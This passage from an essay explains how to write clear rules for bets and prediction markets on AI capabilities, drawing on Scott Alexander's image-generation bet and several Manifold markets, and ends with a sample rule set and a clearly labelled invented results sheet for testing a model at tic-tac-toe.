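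| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The first rule needs the fewest trials, but a very good model fails the test about one time in four. A longer test that allows one or two failures is fairer to the person who bets on the model, and a model that fails 1% of the time is no more likely to pass it.

If the claim is that the model has learned the method, a better rule is that it makes no repeatable error. After each failure, the tester tries the same position 20 more times in new conversations, and the claim fails if the model errs in at least five of them. A position where the model errs 2% of the time almost never triggers this rule, while one where it errs half the time triggers it more than 99% of the time. The rule catches only errors in positions that come up, so the opponent should be free to look for positions where the model errs and return to them.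 The rule also needs a limit on the total number of errors, or a model that fails often but never in the same position would pass.

In other cases, only certain errors are unacceptable. A customer-service agent may sometimes misunderstand a question, as long as it never refunds the wrong amount. The rules can then allow ordinary failures up to a stated rate and no serious ones, provided they define serious failures precisely enough for a stranger to recognise one. The rule of three still applies, so after 300 conversations without a wrong refund, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100. If that is too high, the company needs either a much longer test or a safeguard outside the model, such as software that blocks any refund larger than the price the customer paid.

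## How unclear rules become disputes, and a set of rules written out

People may argue for years about who won a bet even if it has fixed prompts, a set number of trials, a pass mark, a date and a named judge. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made such a bet in June 2022 about programs that generate images from written descriptions. Bets on language models have the same problem whenever somebody has to decide whether an answer fits the request.

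### The image bet

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had just come out. It drew attractive pictures but often mixed up the parts of a request, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Critics said that such programs lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve most of these problems. A reader called Vitor thought they arose because the programs had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving them would be about as hard as building a general AI.

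Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post from July 2025, repeats the terms. On June 1, 2025, the two would give the best image generator of the day, which Alexander could choose, prompts for these five pictures:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory who looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
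4. 3D render: an astronaut in space who holds a fox that wears lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer who stands in a cathedral and holds a red basketball.

The generator would produce ten images per prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images showed the scene "correct in every particular". If the two bettors disagreed, the essayist Gwern would judge.

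Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Helpers had run the prompts through several newer models, and he thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen refused to draw people, and every prompt includes a person, so the helpers had replaced the people with robots. Parti, another Google model, managed two prompts. It also managed a third, but only in the eleventh image, which Alexander did not count.

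Many readers disagreed with his scoring. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to rate the output of AI models, offered to have his raters look at the Imagen pictures. They passed only the cat, so Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. The score changed with the models and with the person scoring:

| Images from | Model | Prompts passed | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
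| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same images | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball's colour still needed a ruling, and Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That ruling could not change the outcome because the other four scenes were successes.

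### Whether the early images met the rule

In 2022, Surge AI asked ten raters whether each Imagen picture matched its prompt. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The raters split five to five on one picture of the llama, partly because they couldn't tell whether the round object at the animal's rear was a bell. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral, and most of the balls looked orange.

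Alexander's best argument was that the bet specified a farmer, and asking for a robot farmer made the scene harder to draw. He thought Imagen would have drawn human farmers as well as it drew robots, and he pointed out that the robot wore a little hat. He may have been right about Imagen, but the bet was about what the pictures showed, and "correct in every particular" makes it hard to give credit for what a model would have drawn under other conditions. The split over the llama is harder to settle, because the terms didn't say how many people had to accept a picture. Even with the llama, Alexander would have had only two successes, so his claim depended on the farmer, the weakest of the three. The terms also set the test for June 2025, and trying one new model after another before then gives the person who bet on success extra chances to get lucky.

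Alexander wrote in 2025 that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people, but Vitor, the other bettor, replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that he had never agreed to this. Vitor also said that nobody had consulted him before the 2022 announcement, and that he woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over. One message asking for his consent before using robots in the prompts would have prevented this part of the dispute.

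The second round of scoring caused more anger. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen (2024) reported that five raters had accepted nine of DALL-E 3's ten cats, two of its ten farmers and none of its other pictures. Two pictures of the astronaut came close. Surge AI asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. They said the fox in one picture wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, they said the astronaut held the fox, but its tongue was out or it had a cherry at its mouth. This is a good way to score a picture because people who know the prompt tend to see what it describes.

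Prediction market traders had given a 62% chance that Chen would award Alexander the win for 2023, and some insulted Chen when he didn't. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community prediction of 90% and the answer No. These questions depended on Chen's satisfaction, while the bet depended on Gwern's, so the same pictures could have produced different verdicts. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, mistakenly identified Chen as the bet's official judge. Anyone forecasting Chen's verdict had to predict his strictness as well as the models' progress, and his first evaluation had already shown how strict he was.

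### What three good pictures in fifty would show

Suppose a model draws each picture correctly 7% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one correct picture in ten, which is pass@10, is

q = 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.516.

The chance of managing this for at least three of the five prompts is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ ≈ 0.322 + 0.172 + 0.037 ≈ 0.53.

A model that gets 13 of every 14 pictures wrong would therefore win the bet for Alexander slightly more often than not. Vitor saw the problem soon after making the bet. In 2022 he commented on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will produce real understanding. Vitor wrote that taking only the best sample made the test too easy for the AI, but that he wouldn't try to back out of the bet.

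The calculation assumes that all five prompts were equally hard, but they weren't. DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 pictures right, or 22%. If that rate had applied to every prompt, DALL-E 3 would have won the bet 99.5% of the time. But nine of the 11 were cats, and it never put the bell on the llama's tail. Requiring three different prompts was stricter than it looks, because the model had to get several kinds of scene right.

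GPT-4o would very likely have won under a much stricter rule too, because a model that draws each scene correctly half the time gets all five right on the first try only about 3% of the time.

It's less clear that the bet tested what the two men disagreed about. Vitor's original claim was about understanding, while Alexander had made a claim about how soon a set of errors would go away. The terms turned both into a question about five scenes with three or four elements each. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander has a strong case that he won on the specifics, but disputes the suggestion that AI has mastered compositionality. GPT-4o didn't get everything right when Alexander gave it a longer prompt, with a fox that wears lipstick, holds a red basketball, reads a newspaper and has a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth.

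In 2025 Vitor said that the terms pointed in the right direction but the examples were too easy, and that he would have won a two-year bet. DALL-E 3's score of two in January 2024 makes that plausible, and the problems took longer to solve than the few months Alexander had first predicted. The result refuted the forecast that models would still fail at such scenes in 2025. It could not settle whether they can handle descriptions of any length, because the terms did not cover that.

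Some readers also worried that a company might have trained its model on the five prompts, which had been public for three years. Alexander answered that models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. One reader suggested a better solution for the next bet, in which Gwern or somebody else would write comparable new prompts that the model must also handle.

### The Numbers Game

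People argued about pictures in the image bet, but a single sentence of rules can cause similar disputes when every result is a number. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* is about a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total. Whoever brings the total to 30 or more wins.

The first player can always win. It is easiest to see why by working backwards:

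1. A player who faces a total from 20 to 29 can win at once.
2. A player who faces 19 has to move to a total from 20 to 29, and so loses against good play.
3. A player who faces a total from 9 to 18 can move to 19.
4. A player who faces 8 has to move to a total from 9 to 18.

The first player therefore starts with 8 and then answers every number x with 11 − x, which brings the total to 19 and then to 30.

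The market's creator planned to play 20 games against GPT-5, choosing his own numbers at random, and look for unforced mistakes. The model makes one when it leaves a total from 20 to 29 although it had a better move. At a total of 19 there is no better move, so that case doesn't count. The model didn't need to win or to know that 8 is the right start. The market would resolve YES if GPT-5 "does not make unforced mistakes" in "90% or more" of the games.

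A trader pointed out that this can mean two things. If "90% or more" refers to games without a mistake, GPT-5 needs at least 18 clean games out of 20. If it refers to games with a mistake, GPT-5 fails only if it errs in 18 or more, so three clean games are enough to pass.

A program that also chooses its numbers at random avoids unforced mistakes in about 27% of its games when it moves first. In a set of 20 games, it would almost never play 18 clean ones, but it would play at least three about 94% of the time. Under the second reading, a random number generator would therefore count as "a tiny bit strategic", so the creator almost certainly meant the first. A model that plays 80% of its games cleanly would nearly always pass under the second reading but only about one time in five under the first.

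Manifold's page shows the market unresolved at 66%, with no reply to the trader's question. The price is a poor measure of what traders expected of GPT-5, because some may have been betting on an 18-game rule and others on a three-game rule. The wording "at least 18 of the 20 games contain no unforced mistake" would have removed the doubt.

### Where disputes come from and how to prevent them

People usually notice ambiguous wording only when they apply the rule to a real result. Another Manifold market asked whether GPT-5 would have a chess rating of at least 2000. The creator said GPT-5 only had to "consistently beat" people with that rating. A trader replied that a player rated 2000 beats such people only half the time, and others asked which of several rating systems the creator meant. The prompt for the cat picture was also ambiguous, because "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing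 a top hat" doesn't make clear who is wearing the hat.

The remedy is a dry run, in which two people separately apply the rules to an existing model's output and compare their scores before anyone bets. If Alexander and Vitor had done this with 50 pictures from DALL-E 2, they might have seen how differently people judge a red basketball. A dry run also shows how far current models are from the pass mark. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) required an image generator to spell "Pizza" correctly on a neon sign in at least 10 of 20 pictures. On the opening day, the creator published a score of 1 of 20.

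That market had a different weakness, which a dry run would not have revealed. The creator allowed himself one early test per day, and any success would resolve the market YES. A model that spells the word correctly 20% of the time has a 0.26% chance of passing a single test. If he had tested it on each of the 260 days between the opening and the deadline, it would have had about a 49% chance of passing at least once.

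Other disputes begin with an event that nobody foresaw, such as Imagen's refusal to draw people. Another example comes from a Manifold market on whether OpenAI would release a better image model than DALL-E 3. While the market was open, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that makes videos. The market's creator had to decide whether a video frame counts as an image, and ruled that for the time being it did.

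A table of odd events with a ruling for each covers the common cases, though nobody can foresee everything. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* says in advance that replies cut short by network errors won't count. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* names a leaderboard as its source, but if the leaderboard is out of date by the deadline, the site's moderators or a consensus of reliable sources may decide the result. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* shows why such a clause is needed, because traders disagreed about whether a company's own announcement of its score should count.

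A creator may also notice a loophole and close it while people are already trading. In April 2026 the creator of Manifold's *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, a market about a computer card game, defined "reliably" as three wins in a row. A trader objected that a model that wins only 10% of its games would do that within a few weeks of constant play. He was right in principle, since such a model would need about 1,110 games on average.

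The creator then explained that the model should have a better than 75% chance of a winning streak within two to three hours. The model has to win about 91% of its games if there is time for only three, but about 63% is enough if there is time for ten. Over the following week he also banned repeated starting positions and prompts that tell the model which actions to take. He tightened the definition of a "solver", a program that evaluates positions for the model, and a trader remarked that the language model itself fits this definition.

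The changes were sensible, but someone who had bet YES on the original terms now held a bet on a harder task. Manifold lists each change with its date, which at least shows which rules were posted when each person traded. A fairer solution is to freeze the rules at the first bet and open a second market for the improved version. In a private bet, both sides can agree to a change in writing.

A result can satisfy the letter of a rule and miss its intent, or the reverse. The Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers. In early 2022 Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI built before one of the next few olympiads would win a gold medal there. The IMO Grand Challenge, an open challenge to build such an AI, required researchers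 to publish its code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky complained that a condition like this could make a prediction count as false even if the capability existed.

The traders later argued about the words "built before". One thought a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, as long as it had never seen them. Another, who had bet 10,000 in play money on NO, pointed out that such a model would have been built after the 2024 contest. The dispute was simple to settle because the market resolved YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged success. Christiano joined the discussion and said he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad. Rules that state their purpose in one sentence and name a person to interpret them can settle most such conflicts before the result is known. Having both would have shortened the argument over retries in the ARC market.

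Alexander's early announcement shows the problem with letting someone judge a result they have a stake in, even if they are honest. He published the pictures and accepted the correction, but he was scoring his own bet. The same problem arises in the chess market whose creator plays the games and asks for adjudication. Another Manifold market depended on whether anyone could find a mathematical problem that its creator could solve and the leading models couldn't. Forecasters who grade themselves can also be too hard on their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author first judged one of her forecasts about AI and mathematics a clear failure, then found the case more ambiguous.

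Both sides can prevent most of these disputes by naming a neutral judge before the first trial. The judge should have no money on the result and should score outputs without knowing which side each score helps. Publishing the transcripts also helps, because anyone can then repeat the scoring. Chen's raters could check Alexander's claim only because he had posted the pictures.

Finally, the model itself may disappear, change or get a new name before the test. The market on OpenAI's "next major LLM" had a rule for some of this: a poll of the creator's Twitter followers, with a threshold of 70%, would decide whether a model was the successor to GPT-4. The result of such a poll depends on who follows the creator. If no other rule can settle the bet, a void clause should cancel it and return the stakes. Manifold calls this verdict N/A. In its market *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath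 benchmark*, the option that the leading model had over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) ended as N/A, presumably because its developer had not published the figure.

### Rules for "model M can play tic-tac-toe"

The following rules are for a bet between a sceptic and a claimant who says that model M can play tic-tac-toe. The rules lead to two separate verdicts, because M may win or draw nearly every game and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit.

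1. **Model.** The parties name the exact version of M, and use its standard temperature and its highest reasoning setting. M may write up to 32,000 tokens per move. It has no tools and no memory of earlier requests.
2. **Prompt.** Every move is a new request with this text: "You are playing tic-tac-toe. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. X moves first. X has taken these squares: (list). O has taken these squares: (list). You are (X or O), and it is your move. A draw is a good result. Think for as long as you like, then end your reply with the number of your square." The lists are in ascending order, so the same position always produces the same text.
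3. **Games.** M plays 50 games against a minimax program that chooses at random among equally good moves. M moves first in 25 of them. The parties play all 50 even if the first verdict is already certain.
4. **First verdict.** A win or a draw is a success. M is "reliably good" if it succeeds in at least 45 games.
5. **Search.** The sceptic then sends M 300 positions, one at a time, and may choose each after seeing the last reply. Each must be possible in legal play and contain at least one move that avoids a forced loss.
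6. **Errors.** M makes an error if its move lets the opponent force a win when another move would have prevented it. Missing a win is not an error. Whenever M makes an error in the games or the search, the referee program sends the same position 20 more times.
7. **Second verdict.** An error is repeatable if M errs in at least 5 of those 20 requests. The verdict is "no repeatable error found" if there is no such position and M has erred in at most 15 different positions during the search.
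8. **Judge.** A named person with no stake decides any case that these rules don't cover. The judge receives a description of the event without the score, and the decision is final.
9. **Records.** The parties publish the referee program, its random seed, and every request and reply.
10. **Changes.** Before signing, the parties play ten games with an older model and score them separately. After the first game with M, they can change a rule only if both sign the change. If the test has not finished 30 days after the signing, any open verdict is void.

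| Event | Ruling |
|---|---|
| M names an occupied square or no square | M loses the game; in the search, this is an error |
| M refuses, resigns or reaches the token limit | The same |
| A technical fault prevents a reply | The program repeats the request |
| The referee program makes a mistake | The parties correct it and repeat the affected trials, whatever their results |
| The company renames M | The test continues if the company confirms that the version is the same |
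| The company withdraws or alters M | A verdict that is already certain stands; any other is void, and its stakes go back |

The prompt contains no advice on strategy, because the claim is that M can play, not that it can follow instructions for playing. The pass mark of 45 in 50 suits parties who want to tell an 80% success rate from a 95% one. Parties who want to distinguish between other rates need a different test.

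The search gives the sceptic the same freedom a clever human opponent would have. The limit of 15 catches a model that errs often but never in the same place twice. The test for repeatable errors is reliable when the model errs in a position almost always or almost never, but weak in between. If M errs in a position one time in five and the search finds such an error, the 20 further requests will confirm it only about 37% of the time.

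### An invented results sheet

The results below are invented, to show how the rules work.

| Result of the 50 games (invented) | Number |
|---|---|
| Draw | 45 |
| Loss after a losing move | 3 |
| Loss because M named an occupied square | 1 |
| Loss because M named no square | 1 |

In two of the drawn games, the connection failed and the program repeated the request. After game 31, the company renamed M and confirmed that the version was unchanged.

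The first verdict is that M is reliably good, with exactly the 45 successes it needed. The sceptic might have wanted to count the two interrupted games as failures, which would have left M with 43. The claimant might have asked for another try in the game where M named no square, which could have raised the score to 46. The table of events had settled how to treat both cases before either side knew they would matter.

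In the search, M made errors in 4 of the 300 positions, well below the limit. The program then repeated those 4 positions.

| Position (invented results) | M's error | Errors in 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| X on 1 and 9, O on 5, M plays O | Took 3 | 14 |
| X on 5, M plays O | Took 2 | 1 |
| X on 1 and 2, O on 3 and 5, M plays X | Took 6 instead of blocking at 7 | 0 |
| Two positions from the games | Named an occupied square; named no square | 0 and 0 |
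| Four positions from the search | Losing moves | 0, 0, 1 and 3 |

The second verdict, that M has a repeatable error, is based on the first row. In 14 of the 20 repeats, M took a corner instead of a side square, which let X create a fork. The other errors look like slips, although M made three errors in 20 repeats of one position, which leaves some doubt about that one.

M lost only one of its 50 games because of this weakness, since the program seldom chose that line of play, but a person who has read the published transcripts can choose it every time. If M answers a corner opening by taking the centre, that person will beat it in about 70% of games.
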